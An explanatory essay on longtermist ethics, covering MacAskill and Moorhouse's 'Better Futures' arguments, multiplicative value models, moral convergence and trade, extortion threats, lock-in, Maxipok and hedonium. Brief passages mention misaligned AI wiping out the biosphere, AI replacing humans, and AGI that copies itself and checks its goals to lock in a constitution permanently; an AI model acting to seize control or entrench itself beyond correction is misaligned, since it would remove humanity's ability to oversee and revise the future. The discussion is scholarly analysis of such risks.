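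Views also differ on what kinds of lives these beings should have. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective-list theory, this future might lack almost everything of value. A hedonist could object to a future full of people who learn, create and form deep friendships, because the same resources would have produced far more bliss in happiness machines.

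Decisions about space may be the hardest to reverse, because Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the first wave of settlement to claim essentially all the resources civilization will ever have. If whoever arrives first keeps what they take, a few people could end up owning almost everything, which is bad if moral diversity is valuable. If everyone alive gets an equal share and can hardly trade, many shares will go to people who waste them or use them to do harm. Some environmentalists, and some people who think preventing suffering matters most, might want to keep most of the cosmos as a nature reserve. Anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock would consider that a catastrophe.

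A broadly liberal society might also ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural or dangerous to public order, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. A hedonist would think this a terrible mistake if the banned goods included the best experiences anyone could have. A religious conservative who thinks technology is destroying traditional ways of life might instead think it a mistake to allow them.

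The *discount rate* here is how much less people value something just because it happens later. Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* lists Sidgwick, Ramsey, Parfit and Cowen among those who defend valuing all times equally. Suppose that a choice in 2100 adds one unit of value that year but removes half a unit from every year from 2300 until a million years from now. Someone who counts each year 2% less than the one before would put the loss at about 0.44 units and approve. Someone who counts all years equally would put it at about half a million units and refuse. If discounting were correct, refusing would be the mistake. (In a similar example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, the losses start in 2250 and come to about 1.2 units at a 2% discount rate, so the discounter would also refuse.)

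All these losses are large only on some moral views. Someone with an easygoing view could accept a small population or a cautious ban and still think the future was nearly as good as possible. The list therefore gives examples of what a fussy view could count as a large loss, but it doesn't independently show that any fussy view is right.

People who are unsure which moral view is right will find it hard to play it safe. Williams considers hedging, as when someone who is unsure whether animals matter becomes a vegan just in case. But a country might be fighting too many foreign wars or too few, and money spent guarding against one error can't be spent guarding against another. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a society too worried about moral error could become so meddling and risk-averse that it loses the freedom and openness it needs to improve.

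Williams recommends making it quicker to find and correct errors. He wants faster intellectual progress, especially in ethics, laws that are easy to change, and savings to pay for reforms. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, the federal government would have had no power to abolish slavery.

### Value as a product

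Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future. The value *V* of a future is the product of *N* factors, which might include happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the factors are independent of one another:

$$V = X_1 \times X_2 \times \cdots \times X_N \qquad\qquad E[V] = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^N$$

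Each extra factor halves the expected value of the future, even though the average factor stays at 0.5. In one example, the factors 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

With five factors, the expected value is 0.031 and the 75th percentile is 0.034. The 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this the best feasible future, although elsewhere in the essay they define that term as the 99.99th percentile.

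They don't calculate how many futures would be mostly-great, but we can derive it from the model. The chance that −ln *X* exceeds *t* is the chance that *X* is below *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, which is *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>. So −ln *X* has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and −ln *V*, the sum of *N* independent variables of this kind, has a Gamma(*N*, 1) distribution. This gives

$$P(V > v) = 1 - v\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{(-\ln v)^k}{k!}$$

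With five factors, the 99.99th percentile is about 0.64, and about 0.6% of futures score above half of that (0.32). If we use the 99.9th percentile as the benchmark, about 1.6% of futures are mostly-great. The model therefore falls below the 1% line that marks a fussy view with the first benchmark but not with the second.

The expected value of 0.031 is about 5% of the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill estimates that the future, if humanity survives, will have 5–10% of the value it might have had. The two figures are similar, but this is weak evidence for the model, because its choice of five factors is arbitrary and MacAskill's estimate also allows for people deliberately trying to make the future good.

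### Testing the assumptions

The factors are probably not independent. A civilization that reasons well about population ethics will probably also reason well about digital beings, and one with a fanatical ideology may get both wrong. At the opposite extreme from independence, all five factors always have the same value *X*, so the value of the future is *X*<sup>5</sup>, its mean is 1/6, and about 13% of futures are mostly-great. The table compares these results with a model that averages independent factors instead of multiplying them. The figures follow from the models' assumptions, and only the first mean comes from Moorhouse and MacAskill.

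| Five factors | Mean value | Best feasible future (99.99th percentile) | Share of futures worth at least half the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.031 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, perfectly correlated | 0.167 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.5 | 0.92 | 62% |

MacAskill notes that correlation can raise the expected value of the future without improving any single factor. He concludes that it could be better for one decision-maker to make all the important choices, even if they do somewhat worse on each. In the five-factor model, a decision-maker who scores the same on every factor could average 0.36 and still match the expected value of five independent choices that average 0.5. MacAskill warns that trying to empower the right people can be uncooperative if it means getting a bigger share for one's own values.

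The model also leaves out the worst that such a decision-maker could do, since a product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never negative. James Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, illustrates the model with ten factors of 0.9, which multiply to about 0.35. But he thinks it is a major mistake to rule out futures worse than extinction, such as one in which humanity spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. If such futures are likely, giving humanity more power could do harm. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* similarly points out that the case for prioritising extinction risk assumes that the expected value of human survival and space settlement is highly positive.

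We can't fix this just by letting the factors go below zero. Two factors of −0.5 multiply to 0.25, so a future with both cruelty and oppression would count as good. A model that includes futures with negative value needs another way to combine harms, and the effect of correlation on expected value would depend on that choice.

The number of factors also affects what people should do about them. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that if value depends on very many factors, people will still get many of them wrong after any improvement. Multiplying the value of the future by ten might only raise it from 10<sup>−10</sup> of the best possible value to 10<sup>−9</sup>. He thinks it is more important to protect futures in which people would get most things right anyway through better knowledge, bargaining and wealth.

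MacAskill replies that this is true if there are 100 factors but may not be if there are five. In either case, perfecting one factor doubles the expected value, from 0.031 to 0.063 with five factors and from about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup> to 1.6 × 10<sup>−30</sup> with 100. He suggests that efforts to improve the future may do the most good when there are few factors, or when those efforts improve many factors together.

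The most important assumption is that goods multiply, as the last row of the table shows. Moorhouse and MacAskill give some reasons for it. On the total view, a huge population is worth almost nothing if its members are the wrong kind of being, because the total is the number of lives multiplied by their average wellbeing. A future of happy, free clones seems far from ideal, and so does one of happy, diverse engineered drones. They also suggest that a person who has everything except good mental health may have a life closer in wellbeing to the median than to the best, and that wealth is distributed roughly as we would expect if many causes multiplied together to produce it.

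The examples of health and wealth support multiplication less than they seem to. Severe depression makes it harder to enjoy friends, work and food, so it's natural for its effects to multiply. But this is a fact about how causes combine to produce wellbeing, not about how intrinsic goods combine to make a future valuable. An objective-list theorist can say that knowledge and friendship each add something of their own. On that view, a future without beauty would lose only the value of beauty. The clones and drones are better evidence for multiplication, but someone who doesn't mind the clones has no reason to accept it.

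### Why the best futures seem close

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the hedonic treadmill to explain why eutopia could seem close even if it is very hard to reach. Our minds exaggerate goods that are just within reach. They compare eutopia to the mirage of an oasis, which moves away as travellers approach. If people reset their expectations after every improvement, they would eventually conclude that a near-best world had always been much further away than they thought.

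Another possible explanation of the treadmill is that the inhabitants of common-sense utopia see plenty of room for improvement because they have got used to their good lives and now underrate them. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument depends on the later judgement being more accurate than the earlier one, and adaptation alone doesn't show that it is.

They also say the analogy could mislead by suggesting that the next improvement will always be obvious. People on the treadmill always want something more, but members of a small civilization might never wish for a larger population, even though the extra people would have been glad to exist.

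## Whether a surviving civilization would reach the best futures by default

On fussy views, few possible futures count as mostly great, but such a future could still be likely if something steered civilization towards it. Very few arrangements of metal will fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Flight also evolved more than once in animals, although they weren't aiming at it, because it helped them reproduce. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether anything would steer a surviving civilization towards a mostly-great future in a similar way.

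Much depends on whether people pursue the good de dicto, meaning that they want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who spends her life helping the poor has this motivation only if she would switch on learning that something else was better. Such people can correct their course as they learn more about value, while others will reach the best futures only if what they already want happens to lead there.

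### Moral convergence

The simplest hope is that nearly everyone with power will come to agree on what is good, be right about it, and act on it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that, under good conditions, even a global dictator would probably work out what is good and act on it.

Almost everyone wants health, wealth and some control over their own life, and many moral disputes are about facts rather than values. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different consequences. But health and wealth are useful for nearly any purpose, so agreement about them is weak evidence of which purposes people would choose once they had plenty of both.

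Some of the agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pushed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People also haven't reflected on morality for very long. Their views could move further apart with more reflection, just as two walkers who set off in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. A note in MacAskill's series models reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. The model assumes that reflection has no preferred direction, though. If the arguments for one moral view are better, people should drift towards it as they reflect.

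Moral progress might be evidence of such a drift. Over the last few centuries, opinion in much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy and the equality of women. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that this trend towards liberal values is evidence for objective moral truths. He thinks many societies moved in the same direction because they were gradually recognizing those truths.

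Moorhouse and MacAskill give other explanations. The liberal wave may have been an accident, and modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberalism may have spread because liberal societies did better economically, but that advantage could disappear if machines replaced human labour. Or globalisation may have rewarded countries for conforming, because conformity makes trade easier and war less likely. Modern people also judge the past by values that the same history gave them, so that history was bound to look like progress. MacAskill's note compares them to people on a beach at sunset, who each see the line of light on the water pointing at them.

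Huemer could still be right, since liberal values could be both true and profitable, but this makes the trend much weaker evidence than it first seems. The trend itself is also in doubt. Jackson and Medvedev, whose paper MacAskill cites but has not vetted, found that Western countries and the rest of the world have grown further apart over the last 40 years on questions such as divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia.

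Even genuine moral progress could stop too early, because some groups can't demand better treatment. Victims of slavery and discrimination helped end those practices by protesting and organising, but chickens can't do that, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Future people could design digital beings that never complain. People who never come into existence can't complain either, and a total utilitarian might say that the world has been getting worse for them. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people.

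### Better advice

Perhaps people disagree because moral philosophy is too hard for them. Bostrom suggests that even our most celebrated philosophers can barely do philosophy at all. Artificial intelligence much more capable than humans could correct factual errors, expose bad reasoning and find arguments that no human would think of. Forethought's essay accepts that this would help, but argues that people would also have to want the advice. For example, someone buying a birthday present for her partner may suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, she would spend the money on strangers, but she will probably buy the present anyway. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, and people may do the same with AI.

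Whether good advice would lead people to agree depends partly on what morality is. Moral realists believe in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, well-advised people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs, but the truth may be strange and demanding. Some realists think that a moral belief motivates whoever holds it. If so, people might avoid learning the truth, much as many would rather not hear a lecture on how much they should give to charity. Other realists think that someone can believe an act is wrong without being any less inclined to do it. If so, everyone might learn the truth and ignore it.

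If there are no such facts, what is good may depend on what each person would want after reflecting in the way she prefers. Morality is then much closer to what people already care about, but they have less reason to agree. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Most possible experiences are ones no human has had. Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are very unlikely to lead both people to the same answer among such a vast number of possibilities.

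The case for convergence is stronger among people who already pursue the good de dicto, meaning they want to do whatever is in fact good. If they treat one another's moral opinions as evidence and share everything they know, their confidence in different moral theories should move closer together. This requires them to believe that they are all asking the same question, and to start from similar assumptions about what counts as evidence. The argument doesn't apply to people who want something in particular. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, sharing information won't make them want the same thing.

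All of this matters less to someone with easygoing values, who may not need others to agree with her.

### Wealth, patience and competition

Selfish wants may run out before moral ones do. Imagine a woman who gets ln *x* units of satisfaction from spending *x* thousand dollars a year on herself, and 0.001 units from each thousand she spends on doing good. Her satisfaction is

$$U = \ln x + 0.001\,y$$

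where *y* is her moral spending. An extra thousand dollars on herself is worth about 1/*x*, which falls to 0.001 when *x* reaches 1,000. So she spends her first million dollars a year on herself and everything after that on doing good. With an income of half a million she gives nothing, and with a billion she gives 99.9%. If future people are millions of times richer than we are, even a weak wish to do good could direct most of their resources.

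The argument shows that rich people will spend most of their money on whatever they tire of most slowly, which might not be doing good. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more shrines to herself. MacAskill and Assadi add the wish to be richer than everyone else. One person with this wish is satisfied once she is the richest, but if many people have it, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People who do want to do good may also be wrong about what is good and, for example, cover galaxies with temples to a god who doesn't exist.

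The evidence from today's rich is discouraging but weak. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. The giving figure is an indirect estimate, based on the roughly $190 billion that people worth over $30 million gave in 2022 and the fact that billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth. A note in MacAskill's series says that giving may be 20–50% of what billionaires spend, because they reinvest most of their returns. Most of their new wealth isn't going to charity yet, but some of the reinvested money may go there later.

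Altruists might also come to own more of the world by being patient. Someone who cares about people in 500 years' time has a reason to save, while someone who mostly cares about the present will spend. Suppose patient altruists own 0.1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows at 5% a year while everyone else's grows at 2%. The altruists would own half of the total after about 240 years. After 75 years, they would still own less than 1%, so this process may be too slow if people make the important decisions this century. A selfish person who expects to live for millions of years also has just as much reason to save, so the patient people who gain wealth need not be altruists.

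Competition could also favour other values. The economist Robin Hanson expects it to reward whatever helps groups survive and grow, and he warns that modern cultures may be drifting into habits, such as having very few children, that would eventually make them shrink. Neither competition nor cultural drift selects for what is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill count this as one way a civilization could miss the best futures even if nearly everyone holds the same moral view, since nobody may be choosing the future. MacAskill and Assadi are more hopeful because they think later generations will probably understand these forces well enough to coordinate against them.

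### Doing good by accident

Hardly anyone in history tried to make the whole world richer, but it became richer because trade benefits both sides. Perhaps people who pursue their own good will make the future near-best in the same way.

Forethought's essay describes two views that together could make self-interest lead to the best futures. One is that the value of the future is the total wellbeing in it. The other is that goodness is a quality of experience, and that having a good experience makes a person more likely to believe it is good. People looking after themselves would then discover the best experiences and fill the future with them. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in both views but aren't confident in either. The best experiences may also be so alien that nobody could have them and remain the same person, in which case self-interest would give no one a reason to produce them.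 Self-interest also wouldn't give people a reason to create happy strangers or to treat digital servants well.

Some things that are valuable in themselves might come about because they are useful. Whatever people want, they will probably need knowledge and complex engineering, which may be valuable in themselves. But people who want something only as a means usually stop pursuing it sooner than people who want it for its own sake. Someone who values books because she wants to be well read will own far fewer than someone who wants as many books as possible. Things pursued only because they are useful might therefore make the future very good compared with today without making it mostly-great.

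### Moral trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route to a mostly-great future is for a minority to pursue the good and bargain with everyone else. The minority could be as small as one person in a million, weighted by power. *Moral trade* is an exchange that leaves the world better according to each side's moral views, even though those views differ. For example, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob could start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering.

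The gains from trade between groups with different values could be enormous on a cosmic scale. Suppose most people think common-sense utopia is about as good as a future can get, while a smaller group is total utilitarian. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the utilitarians. About 20 billion galaxies are in reach, so the utilitarians would give up only one 20-billionth of what they could have had, and the majority would give up almost nothing they cared about. Some groups could also share the same resources, as when hedonists and people who value wisdom create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. AI systems could make such deals easier to find and enforce.

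Trade works badly between two linear views. If one group wants every galaxy full of one kind of mind and another group wants every galaxy full of a different kind, neither has anything to spare that the other wants. People with similar views can be the worst trading partners. Those who agree that worship is supremely important but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

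If the correct view is linear, the value of the future therefore depends heavily on how much that view's supporters own before any trading. Altruists may be unusually common among people with linear preferences, because few others care about distant galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in *N* is altruistic, altruists will make up about ten in *N* of those with linear preferences. If one person in a thousand were altruistic, altruists would be about 1% of that group. If people with linear preferences ended up with nearly all the resources and couldn't gain much by trading with one another, altruists would control about 1% of the cosmos, and some of them would be wrong about what is good.

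Trade also needs many parties who are free to make deals. If a few people hold all the power, the correct view may have no supporters among them. A majority could ban something that matters little to it but that a minority values above everything else. The timing of deals also matters, because people might now give up any claim to distant galaxies in return for a comfortable life, but once they are rich, more galaxies may be the only thing they still want.

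### Threats

Bargaining can also make the world worse. If Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her resources. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he gives in, he has less to spend on what he values. Either way, he would probably prefer a world without Alice. Good people may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

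The damage depends on the moral view. The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's judgements about whether bargaining would lead to a mostly-great future.

| If the correct view has | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A low ceiling, with goods and bads combined and bads not much weightier | Likely | Likely |
| A low ceiling, with goods and bads combined and bads much weightier | Unlikely | Likely |
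| A low ceiling, with goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than extinction | Likely |
| No ceiling (linear) | Unlikely, unless its aims fit well with other people's | Unlikely, unless its aims fit well with other people's |

Preventing threats therefore helps on several views. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system able to do this would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. They admit they haven't looked into threats closely, and little public research exists, partly because people worry that writing about threats could encourage them.

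### Lock-in

All these processes need time, and an early *lock-in* could end them. MacAskill and Assadi use the term for a state that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They describe two main ways it could happen. One involves artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly anything the human mind can. A government could have such a system enforce a constitution. The system could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check itself against the originals to keep its goals from ever changing.

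The other is the division of space. Attackers would have to cross immense distances, and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If this makes defence much easier than attack, whoever first settles a star system could keep it indefinitely. Short-lived power could then have permanent effects. A dictator secure for only ten years might use them to gain another twenty, and develop artificial general intelligence within that time.

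In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued that extinction is permanent, while changes to values and institutions will probably fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. Both views are only judgements, but the argument for improving the long-term future depends heavily on which is right.

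### Guesses about how good the future will be

MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it might be. The arguments about convergence and trade later raised his estimate to about 10%, and further analysis lowered it to 5–10%. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats anything from 1% to 50% as reasonable. Bostrom gives no percentage but is more optimistic, and has suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would move towards the best possible path over time.

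Guesses about survival vary at least as much. In the symposium, MacAskill gave a 1–5% chance of an extinction event this century after which intelligent life never re-evolves on Earth. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, gave about a 90% chance that misaligned AI would wipe out the biosphere this century without an enforced global ban. They were partly answering different questions, since MacAskill's figure leaves out futures in which AI systems replace us.

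Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and there are no other civilizations to count. MacAskill raised his estimate by a factor of five or more because of new arguments, not new observations.

### Whether to improve survival or quality

Let *S* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *F* the expected value of the future if we do, as a share of the best feasible future. The future is then worth *S* × *F*. Perfecting survival would add (1 − *S*)*F*, and perfecting quality would add *S*(1 − *F*). The difference is simple:

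$$S(1-F) - (1-S)F = S - F$$

Quality has more room for improvement than survival whenever the chance of survival is higher than the expected quality. The second row of the table is MacAskill's earlier example. The last row combines a 10% chance of survival, close to Colbourn's figure, with MacAskill's estimate of quality.

| *S* | *F* | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect quality | Ratio |
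|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |

With the figures in the second row, raising the value of a survived future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe. This comparison may still overstate the value of preventing catastrophe, because the worlds that would otherwise suffer one probably have worse futures than average. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and the future is worth 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run (0.38 out of 0.40), so the future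 they saved is worth only about 1.9% on average.

But nobody can perfect either one, so the comparison also depends on how much a little more work on each would achieve. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) says the strongest argument against putting quality first is *tractability*, or how easy it is to make progress. An organisation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic without anyone's permission, whereas rights for digital beings or rules for dividing up space need laws and perhaps treaties, which some people will oppose out of self-interest. Work on settling distant galaxies may also be obsolete by the time it matters, or arrive too late if AI advances quickly.

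Forethought guesses that improving the quality of the future is a problem about 100 times larger than ensuring survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Taken literally, the last two factors cancel and quality comes out 100 times higher in priority, but Forethought claims only that the two problems are at least roughly comparable. For survival to rank higher, improving quality would have to be more than 100 times less tractable than estimated, and Forethought thinks such low tractability is rare. If doubling the effort on a typical problem solves 10% of it, a problem ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, to be 10% solved.

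That is a reason to expect moderate differences in tractability between problems that people can make some progress on. It doesn't apply if, as Mogensen fears, the work achieves almost nothing in the long run because its benefits don't last. On the figures in the last row of the table, the two problems are equally large, so a modest difference in tractability could decide between them.

The claim about neglect is also open to question. Forethought argues that people will spend much more on survival once they see the danger. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% risk of everyone in the country dying. In the symposium, Tremlett objected that officials use this number to choose between small safety investments, and that it means little when applied to extinction.

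### The dispute over Maxipok

Bostrom's Maxipok rule puts avoiding existential catastrophe first, whether that means extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action *x* into two parts:

$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

Here *P* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, *K* is the expected value of the future if we avoid it, and *b* is what happens if we waste our time and money. The first term measures the effect on survival and the second measures the effect on quality. In the paper's example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. If a future in which we survive without this government is worth 1, the government adds 0.01 through survival and loses 0.05 through quality. Creating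 it would therefore be a net loss of 0.04, even though choosing it follows from Maxipok.

The rule would be safe if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing we did could lead to a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption *Dichotomy*. One argument for it is that any civilization above some moral threshold will be drawn to the best path. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what was good and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out.

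If value has a low upper limit, the futures of most surviving civilizations might also be about equal in value. But MacAskill and Assadi think there is no limit to how bad a future can be, because a solar system full of agony seems about ten times worse if it is ten times bigger. Futures could then be terrible to very different degrees. Limiting how good a future can be, but not how bad, can also favour extinction, contrary to Maxipok.

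The third argument is that the best use of resources may be a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, so a future without it would be nearly worthless. They are agnostic about this. Perceived light, sound and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too, which suggests that the best experiences aren't so extreme. People also seem reluctant to swap ten years as good as their best moments for three days of the best possible experience followed by nearly ten neutral years. If the best experience were more than about 1,200 times better than those moments, the three days would be worth more than the ten years. But humans didn't evolve to feel as much joy as possible, so our preferences may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel.

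Even if the best uses are that extreme, different groups could divide up space. If a tenth of the galaxies went to people who used them perfectly and the rest produced almost nothing, the future would be worth about a tenth as much as the best one. Uncertainty about these questions also tends to spread probability across futures of intermediate value.

Dividing space among enough groups could support Maxipok. Suppose a thousand groups have equal shares, and each has an independent 50% chance of using its share perfectly and otherwise wastes it. Almost every future in which civilization survives would then be worth between 45% and 55% of the best, so the future's value would depend almost entirely on survival. MacAskill and Assadi could answer that people might be able to raise every group's chance together, for example by spreading better values before settlement begins. Raising each group's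 chance from 50% to 51% would increase the expected value of the future by 2%.

A defender of Maxipok can also say that Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which can be useful despite exceptions like the world government. To replace it, critics need a rule that would lead people to better choices in practice. MacAskill and Assadi suggest working on "grand challenges", meaning events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. This category is wider, but people will find it harder to tell what belongs in it.

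Much of the dispute depends on how bad a future must be to count as a catastrophe. Perhaps most lock-ins that take us off the best path would leave a future worth less than 10% of what it could have been. Someone who calls such a loss drastic will count preventing it as reducing existential risk, and can accept much of MacAskill and Assadi's advice without giving up Maxipok. Forethought's calculation treats a future as a catastrophe only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so almost all work to prevent these lock-ins counts as improving the future's quality.

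Maxipok is also easier for rivals to agree on. The United States and China could both promise not to do anything that might end the world, but they would struggle to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. In the symposium, the philosopher Tyler John offered the cynical view that most attempts to change humanity's long-term path are power grabs by people with particular values. Moorhouse and MacAskill deny that the main lesson of their argument is to seek power. Someone who holds a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold still controls only a ten-millionth. If people would never converge, that might gain her about a millionth of the value she could get by controlling everything. If many people would converge, the future is worth much more by her values, and they think she could do more good by slightly improving everyone's prospects.

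Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals don't require rivals to agree on values. These proposals include a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and clauses that make major treaties expire unless governments renew them.

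## What the value would consist of

Even if rival groups divided the stars fairly, each would still have to decide what to do with its share. A hedonist who accepts the total view would work out which arrangement of matter produces the most happiness per unit of energy, and make as much of it as she could.

### Filling the stars with pleasure

Carl Shulman set out this idea in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), a post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium. He starts by pointing out that life uses very little of the available energy. The Sun gives off nearly 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, and all the plants on Earth capture roughly 10<sup>14</sup>, about one part in four trillion. Advanced computers could run minds like those of animals on much less energy than brains need, and designers could remove every part of the program that didn't add to the pleasure. Shulman calls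 hardware optimized to produce pleasure *hedonium*, and hardware optimized to produce pain *dolorium*. The EA Forum's entry *Hedonium* gives a broader word, *utilitronium*, which can cover resources arranged to produce anything of ultimate value, such as satisfied preferences.

If a civilization spent even a modest share of a galaxy on hedonium or dolorium, a hedonist could ignore nearly everything else, including all the humans and animals on any number of planets. Her total would be roughly

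$$\text{net pleasure} \approx Q_H H - Q_D D$$

where *Q<sub>H</sub>* and *Q<sub>D</sub>* are the energy that goes into hedonium and dolorium, and *H* and *D* are the pleasure and pain that each produces per joule.

Shulman expects by default that *H* and *D* are equal. He thinks evolution explains why pain often seems more intense than pleasure. An animal that dies loses all its future chances to reproduce, while an animal that mates once gains much less, so a deadly injury may hurt more than an orgasm pleases. Designers of hedonium would have no such reason to limit pleasure. If Shulman is right, a civilization that spent 2% of its energy on hedonium and 1% on dolorium would produce twice as much pleasure as pain, which a hedonist would count as good overall. But if a joule could produce ten times as much pain as pleasure, the pain would outweigh the pleasure five to one.

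Some critics think pain may be more efficient to produce than pleasure. In a comment on the post, Gwern argued that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that horrific pain is easy to induce while pleasure is hard. Shulman replied that these are facts about evolved bodies, which designers of artificial minds need not copy. Knutsson (2017) accepts that future beings could feel more pleasure and pain than humans can, but disputes that the two can be produced equally efficiently. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* raises the possibility, found in some Epicurean thought, that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If so, hedonium could be no better than perfect contentment.

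Another commenter doubted that much hedonium would ever exist, because competition favors whoever reproduces rather than whoever feels best. Large amounts are most likely in worlds where powerful groups want it, and their rivals there could extort resources by threatening to make dolorium. *Q<sub>H</sub>* and *Q<sub>D</sub>* may therefore rise together.

### What one missing value could cost

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky would regard a galaxy of hedonium as a disaster. In *Value is Fragile*, on the site Read the Sequences, which dates from 2009, he claims that any future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. He illustrates this with minds that have nearly all human values but lack one:

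- A mind without the human dislike of repetition finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that values the feelings people enjoy, but not what the feelings are about, goes around feeling that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either.
- A mind that doesn't value experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky isn't sure that a mind like the last one is possible, and he says that only some missing values would do this much damage. A hedonist can agree with him about the last mind, since a universe without experience contains no pleasure. But she will say that the first mind, which replays one experience, has produced something close to the best possible world if that experience is pleasant enough.

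Yudkowsky also argues that such minds wouldn't correct themselves. Intelligence alone wouldn't make them keep seeking novelty, because trying new things is useful only for a while. A mind with a million days ahead of it might spend a thousand of them trying different things and the other 999,000 repeating the best one. Humans want continual novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky considers an accident of how we evolved.

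Some people would rather leave the future to strange beings with values of their own than impose human ones on it. Yudkowsky says he would be delighted by a galaxy full of beings he couldn't understand, but he adds that wanting such a galaxy is itself a human value. A mind that only wanted paperclips would have no reason to create one.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects variety to appear by itself. But it doesn't show that a world lacking one value is worth almost nothing rather than somewhat less. That would require values to multiply rather than add, or at least that the other values count only if a few essential ones are present. Yudkowsky relies on readers' reactions to his cases and on arguments in his other essays to support this.

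Anyone who values novelty also needs to say what counts as new. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, reproduces a summary of Yudkowsky's view that people want to get bored with playing the same level of a video game over and over, but not with breathing. On this view, changing the shade of the game's pixels doesn't make it a different game.

### A thousand copies of one good life

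Suppose one computer runs a blissful life, and then a thousand computers run exactly the same life. To judge whether the second case is a thousand times as good, we first need to know how many lives it contains. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Bostrom compares two answers. According to *Duplication*, two brains in identical states have two experiences that feel the same, while according to *Unification*, they share a single experience.

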